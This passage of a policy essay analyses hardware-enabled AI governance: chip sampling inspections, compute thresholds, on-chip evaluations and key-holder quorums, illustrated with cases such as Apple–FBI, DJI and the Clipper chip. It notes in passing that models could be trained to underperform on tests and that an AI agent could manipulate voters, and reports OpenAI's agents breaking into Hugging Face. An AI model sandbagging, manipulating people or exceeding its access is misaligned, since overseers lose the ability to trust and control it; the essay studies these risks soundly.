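Supporters of hardware rules have a good reply to much of this, which is that the enclosure can be breakable as long as breaking it leaves a mark that someone will find. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and tries to detect violations rather than make them physically impossible. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper-evidence is enough for verification. They note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's chips, especially if there were also cameras.

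Inspectors need not examine every chip. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample of about 1 in 1,000 finished devices at the factory and testing them thoroughly, in some cases by imaging the circuits. If p is the share of devices sampled and n is the number that an attacker has altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 altered chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report mislabels this formula as the chance that the sample includes none.) With 3,000 altered chips the chance is about 95%, and with 20,000 it is almost 100%. An attacker with only 1,000 altered H100s would have to run them at full speed for about 19 months to complete an unrecorded run of 10²⁶ operations. Sampling therefore works well against attempts to evade a limit on training,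 but it gives almost no protection to a model that one altered chip could leak, because the chance of picking that chip is 0.1%.

The 63% figure also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they inspect. Aarne and Petrie would allow the most expensive tests, such as imaging, on only part of the sample. If inspectors imaged one in ten of the sampled chips, and only imaging could reveal the alteration, the chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips would fall to about 10%.

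A factory sample also can't reveal what owners do after delivery. For that, Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections in data centres. If inspectors drew a new sample of 1 in 1,000 chips each year and the same 1,000 altered chips stayed in place, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one within three years. The risk of being caught might deter a company that expected to be in business for decades, but detection would probably come too late to stop a month-long training run.

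Genuine hardware failures would complicate these inspections. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Repair technicians have a legitimate reason to open the machines, and an owner could report an altered chip as broken or lost. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The devices would also log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain those periods.

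Protecting the factory would take even more people. In Aarne and Petrie's plan, each major bloc would keep a representative on site, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Staff would assign chips at random to testing centres and customers, so that an attacker could not arrange to buy a batch they had altered. Intelligence agencies would be invited to try to beat the system and rewarded if they succeeded. An attacker would have to get past several independent checks, so Aarne and Petrie are probably right that the factory would not be the weakest point. But the plan would require a company such as TSMC to let rival governments watch its production lines.

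Registries, inspectors and factory observers belong to the administrative layer. Aarne and Petrie say the system could do without a registry only if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof, they could always block violations, and nobody was worried about unprotected chips. They consider this very unlikely when governments first come to rely on the technology. As long as the system needs a registry, an interested party could capture the agency that keeps it, or a government could pressure the agency to skip a site. The agency could also run short of staff, as the US Commerce Department did when enforcing its export controls.

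Checking the seal on a chip's enclosure is a narrower job than judging whether a developer has behaved responsibly, so a sympathetic official would find it harder to ignore a violation. Several rival states could also send their own inspectors, who would be harder to pressure as a group than a single regulator. But if a government expelled them all, its chips would keep enforcing the rule only until its engineers learned to defeat the enclosures.

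## What a chip can and cannot judge

Even if engineers solved these problems and built an enclosure that nobody could open, the chip inside would enforce only the rules it could check. The third premise of the argument for hardware is that the rules that matter can be put in a form a chip can check. A chip can clearly check a limit on operations, but it probably can't check a ban on mass surveillance, one of the two limits in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

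### What the device can observe

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could count operations and also log a hash of the training data, so that a developer could later prove to an auditor which data it used. The processor might show whether the developer used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It could confirm how many chips are wired together and how fast data can leave the group, which would let a regulator exempt small clusters. It could also log every device that receives a copy of a model.

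These are all facts about computations and machines, whereas laws and contracts are usually concerned with what people do with them.

| A device can check | It cannot tell from this |
|---|---|
| How many operations went into a model | What the model can do, or how dangerous it is |
| Which data the developer used | Whether anyone collected the data lawfully |
| Which chips hold a copy of the model | Who is using them, and for whose benefit |
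| Roughly where a chip is | What people do with its results |
| Whether an approval has a valid signature | Whether the signer had good reasons |

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third flexHEG report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a chip that would lock itself if used for a military purpose. They doubt that this is practical, because it would be hard for the chip to detect that it was controlling a drone at all, let alone "whether it is dropping packages or bombs". Flying to a point and releasing a load may involve the same calculations either way. In their other example, a security team and a criminal run the same search for weaknesses in a computer system, one to repair them and the other to exploit them.

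A trusted third party could supply the missing context. But Aarne and Petrie point out that this party would then have the power to decide which uses the chip allowed.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long distinguished between rules and standards, and Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides much of this afterwards. Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the details, but they are cheaper to apply. If a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard and saves $1,000 each time somebody applies it, it pays for itself after 10,000 cases. Standards suit conduct that is rare or varies a great deal, because most of a rule's details would never be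 used.

A chip can apply a rule billions of times at almost no cost, which by Kaplow's reasoning is a strong argument for automation. But it can apply only rules whose content someone has already specified.

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), explained why lawmakers cannot settle every case in advance. A rule that no vehicle may enter a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges "open texture". Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in a case until it comes up. When the toy car arrives, someone has to choose between the children's fun and other visitors' peace. Lon Fuller, replying in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's argument, thought that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose.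 If local patriots wanted to put a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck would be a vehicle, but keeping it out would hardly serve that purpose.

The rule "no mass surveillance" leaves a lot open to interpretation. Rescuers looking for a missing hiker could run a program that matches phone-location records to names. So could a health department tracing an epidemic, an advertising company, or an agency compiling files on protesters. To turn the ban into a check that a chip could run, an engineer would have to decide how many people count as "mass", find a way to recognise surveillance and, if the ban protects only Americans, determine nationality from records that may not mention it. If the engineer set the limit at 10,000 people, the agency could avoid it by processing 9,999 at a time, while the health department would have to stop in the middle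 of an epidemic.

The Pentagon's preferred wording, "all lawful uses", would be no easier to check. Whether a search is lawful may depend on a warrant, on who ordered it and on a recent court ruling.

People also disagree about such words, so vagueness is a problem for institutions too. It lets a captured official read the rule generously. But an official or a judge can ask what the records are for, hear both sides and correct an earlier mistake. A chip would apply the engineer's first guess at what the words mean to every case until somebody signed an update.

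### Why copiers can recognise banknotes

Some legal rules are suitable for a machine to enforce. Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that one copier was detecting a pattern of five small circles that appears on many countries' notes. He named the pattern the EURion constellation. Since 2003 the image editor Photoshop has also blocked users from opening pictures of many banknotes, using separate detection software from a group of central banks.

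The task is easy to automate because central banks design the notes and can print a fixed pattern on them. The copier needs no information about the person using it. It blocks a teacher preparing a lesson as well as a counterfeiter, but few people have a good reason to copy a banknote accurately, and those who do can ask the central bank for an image. Manufacturers adopted the technology voluntarily because it loses them few sales and they don't want to be known for helping counterfeiters. The rule can be useful without being perfect, since it stops casual counterfeiting and the police still deal with people who have printing presses.

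The closest equivalents in AI concern biology. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a guarantee processor could run simple detectors for particularly risky types of biological data, or a similar device in a DNA synthesiser could block sequences from extremely dangerous pathogens. Executive Order 14110 already set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

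These checks would be less reliable than the copier's. The copier looks for marks that central banks put on their own notes, whereas a developer could disguise data before loading it to avoid detection. The checks would also need more exceptions, because legitimate researchers use data on dangerous pathogens, for example to design vaccines. Records used for mass surveillance would have no recognisable mark, because the people planning it would not add one.

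### A number that stands in for danger

A chip cannot check how dangerous a model is, so the usual substitute is the number of operations used to train it. This works only while that number keeps roughly the same relation to the danger, and better algorithms steadily change that relation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to put 179 models on one scale of capability, then related a model's capability C to its training operations F:

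C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from families of models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep C the same after a year, log F must fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. The logarithm is natural, so F falls by a factor of e¹·⁷⁷, or roughly six.

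At that rate, in two years a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ / 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The 20,000 H100s that now need 29 days at full speed could then finish in about 19 hours, or 560 of them could do it in 29 days. A chip with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ would count every operation correctly and let the run go ahead. The limit would have to halve about every four and a half months to keep blocking the same capability.

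The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only three model families, and their results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. After two years, the computation needed could be anywhere from 10²⁶ down to 4 × 10²² operations. In an older study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match a well-known image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year, much less than sixfold. The formula also assumes that improvements help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many help more in large runs. If so, small developers would catch up more slowly than the sixfold figure implies.

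Evidence from a leading developer is consistent with the central estimate. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these included models that set new performance records. The general threshold in the 2023 order would not have covered them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation, and added that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded the threshold, because the disclosure covered only "most" models.

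Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of progress.

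Meanwhile, Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Both proposals make sense, but no single threshold can solve the problems they address for long. Developers keep using more computation, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, including some that are no longer remarkable. Dangerous capabilities also need less computation over time, so some of them fall below the threshold.

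Aarne and Petrie answer the efficiency objection by arguing that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest developers should stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Governments could then keep renegotiating the thresholds and govern only the most capable models at any given time. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to slow a race between leading developers, although Ho and colleagues' figures suggest a limited effect even there. They estimate that leading models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, and would still gain about 0.3 if training computation stayed fixed. The answer is much weaker if the aim is to keep a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, away from everyone, because it then depends on defences improving faster than the capability spreads.

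Developers can also structure their training to stay below a limit. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a "mixture of experts", a system that sends each question to one or more of several specialised networks. If a developer trained ten such networks separately with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each, every run would be under a limit of 10²⁶, though the whole system would have used 9 × 10²⁶. The guarantee processor could not easily detect that each network was part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single large one, and suggest setting limits with this in mind. They also suggest that developers report what each model is for, so that a regulator can look for suspicious groups of similar runs. Developers could also get round the limit by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The outputs arrive as ordinary data, and Petrie and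 colleagues list computation hidden in training data among the open problems.

Using a different measure does not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but described its drawbacks. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

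### Tests during training

A more direct rule would depend on what a model can do. The chips could run an automated evaluation at regular intervals during training and stop the training if the score passed a set limit. Petrie and colleagues add that the device could keep the model secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer, and reveal only the result. Researchers have built a prototype of this using confidential computing. Unlike a limit on operations, this rule would adjust automatically to better algorithms, because a more efficient model would reach the score limit sooner.

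But the developer has a strong reason to train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult open problem". Keeping the test questions secret helps, but checking that nobody has trained the model to underperform is hard without exposing the details the system is supposed to protect.

Some tests also need people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success. A chip could confirm which model the novices had used, but it couldn't run the trial.

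Tests also go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks stop distinguishing between leading models within years or even months. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that developers argue a model is safe to release partly by showing that it cannot do certain things, and they are running out of tests that a strong model fails. A chip that required a low score on an old test would eventually block every new model, harmless or not. In a call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play in governance. Building today's tests into hardware would make that problem harder to fix.

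### Safeguards that the owner cannot remove

Chips are better suited to controlled deployment, in which a model can run only on approved devices and with set safeguards. Like the copier, the guarantee processor would only have to recognise a fixed pattern. It could compare the hash of a safety filter with that of the approved version and block the model from running if they differed. At present, anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it without the filter. With this check, removing the filter would require breaking into the device.

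A chip could confirm that a filter was present, but not that it worked. The filter is usually another AI model that estimates whether a request is harmful, based on examples its developer chose. An agency that wanted files on 100,000 people could ask about them one at a time, and each request might look like an ordinary background check. If the filter did refuse, the company that trained it would have decided what counted as surveillance.

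Aarne and Petrie discuss a drone whose AI understands "offense" and "defense" and refuses to take part in attacks. They rank this among the most speculative ideas in their report. The hardware could at best verify that the developer had trained the AI in a certain way, so the drone's refusal would depend on how well the training worked. They also suggest a much simpler rule requiring developers to spend a minimum amount of computation on supervising each model they deploy. A chip could check this, which might stop rivals from cutting their safety budgets to get ahead, but it could not check whether the supervision was any good.

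### Who judges when a chip needs a licence

An operating licence leaves the difficult questions to an office, which can read the developer's plans, interview its staff, commission trials with human volunteers and consider past conduct. The office applies what Kaplow calls a standard, but before the training run rather than after it, so nobody has to list in advance every feature that would make a run unacceptable.

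*Resourced Authority* makes this division explicit. In its scheme for governing AI agents, one part of the system attests to facts, such as which model ran and how much computation it used. Another part decides what those facts mean and whether the agent did harm, and people can challenge a finding of harm. People affected by an agent also contribute units of a special currency for or against letting it run. Each side's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so the number of contributors counts for more than their wealth. Five supporters who give 4 units each produce (5 × √4)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces only 36. The agent may then run if it also meets the safety conditions and minimum levels of support. The chip receives only the resulting licence. The scheme excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, for which a vote would be unsuitable,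 and relies there on a safety ceiling that somebody else has to certify.

Officials could also make some judgements in advance. Petrie and colleagues suggest that officials might sign popular models, together with their safeguards, as permanently safe. Most chips could then run those models without a licence. But people sometimes discover a dangerous use for a model long after its release, and the office could not reliably withdraw the approval.

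A licence does not let the office control what happens to the results either. It might approve a training run for a model that finds software flaws, and the developer might later sell the findings to criminals. The office could refuse the developer's next licence only if it found out about the sale. The chip can stop a developer from bypassing the office, but it cannot make the office ask the right questions or prevent it from approving a run under pressure from a minister.

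## Who can change the rule afterwards

A minister who wants an exception to a rule built into a chip has to get it from whoever signs the chip's licences and updates. The argument for hardware therefore holds only if these key holders are harder to persuade or pressure than the regulator they replace, which the chip itself does not guarantee. That depends on how many of them have to agree, how much power governments have over them, and whether they want to keep the rule themselves.

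### No key, one key or several

If designers fix a limit permanently in a chip's circuit, someone who later captures the manufacturer or the regulator still cannot change it. By Schelling's reasoning, threatening them is also pointless, as long as whoever makes the threat knows the limit is locked. Someone could still override the limit by breaking into the chips, and a government could order manufacturers to leave it out of the next generation. The drawback is that nobody could repair a flaw or update an outdated threshold until owners replaced the chips.

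If one company or agency holds the signing key, it can repair a flaw within days. But anyone who wants to change the rule then has only one party to capture or threaten, and a court with authority over that party can order it to sign. A thief who copies the key can sign changes without anyone's consent. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the security modules in cars, describes how a carmaker's root key authorises lower-level keys, which then sign the updates. It warns that someone who obtained the private keys could install validly signed malicious software on a whole fleet.

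A quorum spreads the power to change the rule among several signers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a procedure in which the chip stores the public keys of n approved signers and a required number of signatures, k. The chip ignores duplicates and signatures from anyone else, and accepts an update once it has counted k valid signatures. Changing the rule therefore takes k signers, and blocking a change takes n − k + 1. If the chip requires five of seven signatures, five signers can change the rule and three can block a change. Threatening one signer yields at most one signature, and no single court can order enough signatures if the signers live in different countries. Repairs also have to wait until five signers agree.

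### A company that refused to sign

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. The phone had a four-digit passcode and would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. A computer could have tried all 10,000 codes without that limit, so in 2016 the FBI sought a version of the operating system that removed it. The phone would run only software signed with Apple's key, so the FBI needed Apple to sign the new version.

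On 16 February a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign that software, relying on a general statute from 1789, the All Writs Act. Apple refused, arguing that the same power would let the government make any technology company undermine its own products. Two weeks later a judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar demand in a drug case. The day before the hearing in California, the government asked for a delay, and on 28 March it said it had unlocked the phone with outside help. The FBI's director later indicated that this had cost more than $1.3 million.

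Apple resisted for six weeks, until the FBI found a way into the phone without Apple's help. No appeals court decided whether Apple had to sign the software, and the government had a serious case. It was investigating a mass murder under court supervision, and the phone belonged to the attacker's employer, a county government that had agreed to the search.

Apple had already tried to put itself in the position of Schelling's bank manager. From 2014 it designed iPhones so that it could no longer extract customers' data, even with a warrant. But it kept the key that signs updates, and the FBI asked it to use that key instead. A company that gives up one power over its devices may still face demands to use another.

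An AI chip company that issued operating licences might have a harder time in court than Apple did. The government's case against Apple relied on a 1977 Supreme Court ruling that made a telephone company help with an investigation. Apple replied that the telephone company already collected the relevant records as part of its business, whereas Apple would have to create something new. A licensing company would routinely sign licences, so a court could order it to sign another without asking it to write any software.

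### A company that changed its mind

A key holder can also drop a rule without a court order or any proven threat. After someone crashed a DJI drone on the White House lawn in 2015, the Chinese company, the world's leading drone maker, set up no-fly zones around places such as hospitals and government buildings, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. The drones would not take off inside a zone, and they slowed down and hovered if they approached one. DJI could make exceptions. An airline that wanted to inspect its planes, for example, could have its drone operators unlock a restricted area by registering a phone number and a credit card (Fortune, 2015).

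On 13 January 2025 DJI began replacing the no-fly zones on most of its drone models in the US with warnings that the operator can ignore, as it had begun doing in Europe a year earlier. DJI (2025) explained that it had introduced the limits when there were few formal rules for drones, and that regulators now hold the operator responsible. The US Federal Aviation Administration told Popular Science that it does not require manufacturers to restrict where drones fly, so DJI needed nobody's permission. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that the limits had made flying safer. Less than a week before the announcement, a DJI drone had reportedly hit a plane that was fighting wildfires in Los Angeles.

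The change was not clearly a case of capture or pressure. The US government had been restricting imports of DJI drones, but heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* found it unclear whether this had influenced the decision. DJI's stated reasons may have been its real ones. The motive made no difference to anyone relying on the limit, because DJI had created the rule voluntarily and was equally free to remove it.

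DJI could leave operators to install the new version themselves, since they only had to click "Update" and many had an obvious reason to do so. Tightening a rule is harder, because owners will avoid the update unless their devices stop working without it. A signed update that loosens a rule on chips can therefore spread more easily than one that tightens it.

### Seven signatories

A simple calculation shows how much a quorum might help. Suppose seven parties hold keys, and an interested group has a 20% chance of capturing each party. Each party also has a 20% chance of refusing to sign when the rule needs to change. All these events are independent. The percentages are invented because nobody knows the true ones, so only the pattern matters.

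If the chip requires five signatures, the group succeeds when it captures five, six or all seven parties:

21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.0047

That is about 0.5%. A needed change fails if at least three parties refuse, and the probability of that is about 15%. The same method gives the other rows.

| Signatures required | The group can change the rule | A needed change fails |
|---|---|---|
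| One key holder | 20% | 20% |
| Four of seven | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Five of seven | 0.5% | 15% |
| Six of seven | 0.04% | 42% |
| Seven of seven | 0.001% | 79% |
| Nobody can change it | 0% | 100% |

Requiring signatures from four of seven key holders is better than relying on a single key holder, both for stopping captured changes and for letting repairs through. Beyond four, each additional signature adds less protection than the last and blocks more repairs. If attempted captures and needed repairs arise equally often, going from four to five is worthwhile only when a captured change would do more than 4 times as much harm as a failed repair. The threshold rises to 64 times for going from five to six, and to 1,024 times for going from six to seven. Someone who thinks that one forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe might still require all seven signatures. Someone who expects the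 rule to need frequent correction would stop at four or five.

The chip could require different numbers of signatures for different changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within an agreed range. This would work for a threshold, because a chip can check that 10²⁵ is lower than 10²⁶. It would not work for security repairs, which are often the most urgent changes, because a chip cannot check whether a new version of its counting program removes a flaw or introduces one. An attacker who controlled a few signers would label a harmful update a repair so that it needed fewer signatures.

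An update can also change who signs the next one. This is useful if a signatory loses its key or a government collapses. But five captured signers could remove the other two from the list and still require five signatures. Even if honest people later regained four of the five organisations, they could not undo the change without the fifth. In the table, capture is a single event with a small probability, but its effects could last as long as the chips.

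### Signatories who answer to the same government

The calculation depends heavily on the signatories being independent. Suppose instead that five of the seven are companies and agencies in one country, and that its government has a single 20% chance of getting all five to agree together. Each signatory is as easy to influence as before, but the chance of capture under the five-of-seven rule rises from 0.5% to 20%, the same as with one key holder. If four of the seven are in that country, the chance is about 10%, and if three are, about 4%.

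The Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls but let investigators decrypt them with a key unique to each chip. To prevent misuse, the US government split each key into two parts and gave them to different escrow agents, organisations that hold something on behalf of others. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), having one part made decryption no easier than having neither. An agency that wanted to listen in had to certify to both agents that it had legal authority for a wiretap, and tell them the chip's serial number and how long the authorisation lasted.

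This was a quorum of two out of two, and the split was mathematically sound. But one agent was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other was a division of the Treasury. Both departments answered to the president. Using the same invented 20% for each agent, the chance of capturing both would be 4% if they were independent, but 20% if one government could direct both. The key in each chip was permanent, but the attorney general had written the release procedures and could change them without asking Congress.

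Critics saw this at the time. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted that "escrow" ordinarily implies an independent trusted party. Others suggested adding an agent from the courts or the private sector, or letting users choose their own. NIST told the Senate that a government working group was looking at organisations outside the Cabinet departments.

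Hardly anyone used the Clipper chip, so it doesn't show that the two agents would have given way. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that a user could forge the data that identified a chip's key to investigators, because the check on that data was only 16 bits long. Forging it took about 40 minutes, which was too slow for most telephone calls. The larger problem was that buyers had alternatives and did not want a telephone built to let the government listen. By 1996 the chip was defunct, and the Justice Department had been its only significant customer. Distrust of the key holders was one reason for its failure, so poorly chosen signatories can ruin a voluntary scheme before anyone captures them.

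For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie would give the keys to major states or groups of states. Rival states are much less likely to yield to pressure at the same time than two departments of one government, so they are better signatories than any set of companies from a single country. But a developer with business in all of them could lobby each one, and a shared fear of falling behind another country could lead them all to relax a limit at once.

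*Resourced Authority* replaces a fixed list of signatories with an electorate of the people an AI agent affects. It would be difficult to pressure thousands of voters individually. To avoid constantly switching an agent on and off, the scheme requires a larger margin of support to start it than to keep it running. It also relies on some other system to confirm that each voter is a distinct human. The paper names manipulation of voters by the agent as the main unsolved problem, and an agent that persuaded enough of them would get a valid licence.

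### When the signatories disagree

A failed vote has worse consequences when a rule is built into chips than when it is written into law. A law stays in force if legislators cannot agree on an amendment, but firmware with compulsory updates expires, and the chips lock if no new version arrives in time.

Aarne and Petrie propose a basic arrangement to deal with this. Every approver must sign a new rule, each version lasts for perhaps three months, and a smaller number of approvers can extend the current version. Requiring fewer signatures for an extension makes the chips much less likely to lock. With three approvers, each with the invented 20% chance of refusing, a unanimous update fails 49% of the time. If approvers who refuse the update also refuse an extension, the chips lock 49% of the time when an extension needs all three signatures, 10% when it needs two, and 0.8% when it needs one.

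That seems to favour letting any single approver extend the rule. But then a state could publicly agree to a stricter rule, secretly sign an extension of the old one, and keep using it in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer rule existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could attest to the version they are running, although a state might claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. They also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that nobody could approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

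Requiring a high quorum for extensions makes extortion possible. Two of three approvers could refuse to extend until the third made concessions. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one approver has secretly learned to bypass the mechanism on its own chips. The quorum would make this attack more damaging, because that approver could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign and keep running its own.

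A large state would probably insist on a veto anyway, because the others could otherwise outvote it and pass a rule that slowed down the type of chip it mainly used. If passing a rule takes k of n votes, a veto requires at least n − k + 1, which leaves the others one vote short. (Aarne and Petrie's figure, n − k, is one too low.) Each veto moves the system towards unanimity and the bottom of the table. A new restriction also has to satisfy whichever approver is most willing to take risks.

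Requiring unanimity causes another problem if one side cheats. Suppose two rival blocs have locked their chips at 10²⁶ operations, and one breaks its locks. The other cannot lawfully lift its own limit in response, because it needs the cheater's signature. It would have to work out how to break its own locks, and the cheater would have a head start.

Aarne and Petrie model this as a race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If D is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and P is the probability that the first to cheat wins otherwise, a side has no reason to cheat as long as

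W × (1 − D) × P < 1

With W = 1.5 and D = 0.1, the agreement is stable if P is below about 74%. Locks that the honest side cannot remove increase P. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification, which leaves each side free to respond at once, would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules. They make an exception if breaking the rule for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, which they did not find plausible in April 2025. The result is sensitive to their assumptions, since raising W to 2 with the same D lowers the threshold to 56%.

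### Key holders who do not want the lock

The people who hold the code may fear being locked out more than they fear misuse. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, some of which were held by allied forces. The locks were supposed to stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher command. The military later fitted a comparable lock to the launch system of its Minuteman missiles, in silos in the United States.

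Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force in charge of the missiles, had set the code to eight zeros. By Blair's account it stayed that way until 1977, and the launch checklist required crews to check that the dials showed only zeros. Commanders worried more about the lock delaying an authorised launch than about an unauthorised one. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile, but Blair stood by his story. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat it as fact, though it rests largely on Blair's testimony.

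If Blair was right, the command that legitimately held the code chose one that made the lock useless, without any theft or bribery. Other precautions remained, including a requirement that two officers turn their keys together, but those officers answered to the same command. Even if the Air Force was right, commanders still had the motive Blair described, because the missiles were meant to be ready at short notice.

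Some holders of AI licensing keys would have the same motive. A defence ministry that licensed its own chips could ask for a year's licences in advance in case a war cut its connection to the licensing office. A cloud company might do the same to avoid interrupting its customers. These requests would be reasonable, but granting them all would mean the lock rarely stopped a chip. The key therefore has to belong to someone who suffers if the rule fails, and not only if the chips stop. Rival states meet this condition better than a chip's owner or seller, because each would want the lock on the other's chips to work.

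### Limits on what anyone can sign

Dalrymple's original plan for flexHEG would have made the choice of key holders matter less, because it built in restrictions on future rules. The device would have rejected any update that added a backdoor, a kill switch or a requirement to report to an authority, however many signatures the update had. A government that controlled the whole quorum could have changed a threshold but could not have turned the chips into surveillance tools.

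Petrie and colleagues gave up this aim, at least for early devices, and explained why in an appendix. The device would need a formal language for writing rules, exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" in that language, and a bottom layer of firmware to check every new rule against those definitions. Nobody could update that layer, so engineers would have to get it right the first time. The language would also have to be rich enough to express the rules governments might need, yet simple enough for people to work out everything a rule could do.

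It is hard to define what the permanent layer should ban. Suppose it bans any rule that makes a chip send reports to an authority. The signatories could still require the chip to stop unless its owner supplies a new certificate each week, and an agency could give certificates only to owners who disclose what they are running. Owners would then have to report even though the chip sends nothing. Banning all such certificates would close this gap, but it would also ban operating licences. Kill switches are hard to define too. If chips lock when an update expires, signatories can switch them off by not signing the next one, so compulsory updates are already very close to a kill switch.

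Petrie and colleagues also saw little guarantee that those with the power to set the rules would agree to limit their own power, and thought that states might regard a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. The promise of privacy had failed because a chip cannot observe malicious intent, so authorities would need some information from owners, and because nobody could justify trusting an untried device without physical inspections. Petrie and colleagues concluded that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original plan was to use the devices for verification, and perhaps for binding commitments, without any forced updates.

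Aarne and Petrie describe a restriction on future rules that would be easier to build, a ratchet that lets rules become only more permissive. It needs no formal language, because designers could get the same effect by making updates voluntary. Owners would install only the versions that gave them more freedom, so a captured quorum could not impose new burdens on them. Aarne and Petrie imagine starting with a strict limit after a serious accident, then adding exceptions as evidence of safety accumulated. But owners could also refuse an update that fixed a hole in the original rule.

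A ratchet that only lets rules become looser protects owners from the key holders, but it does nothing for people who rely on the limit. Captured or frightened signatories could still relax the limit, and owners would gladly install the change. This ratchet would have allowed DJI's 2025 update, which removed its no-fly zones. A ratchet that only let rules become stricter would have blocked that update, but it would also have stopped DJI from correcting a zone drawn in the wrong place.

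## Who decides what goes into the chip

Before a chip can enforce a rule, people have to choose the rule and get manufacturers to build it in, through a statute, a regulation, a treaty or a company's own decision. Lobbyists can influence all of these, and if the rule is already weak when it reaches the factory, nobody needs to capture a key holder later. A company also has more reason to fight over the wording of a limit it expects to last as long as its chips than over an ordinary regulation it could get changed later.

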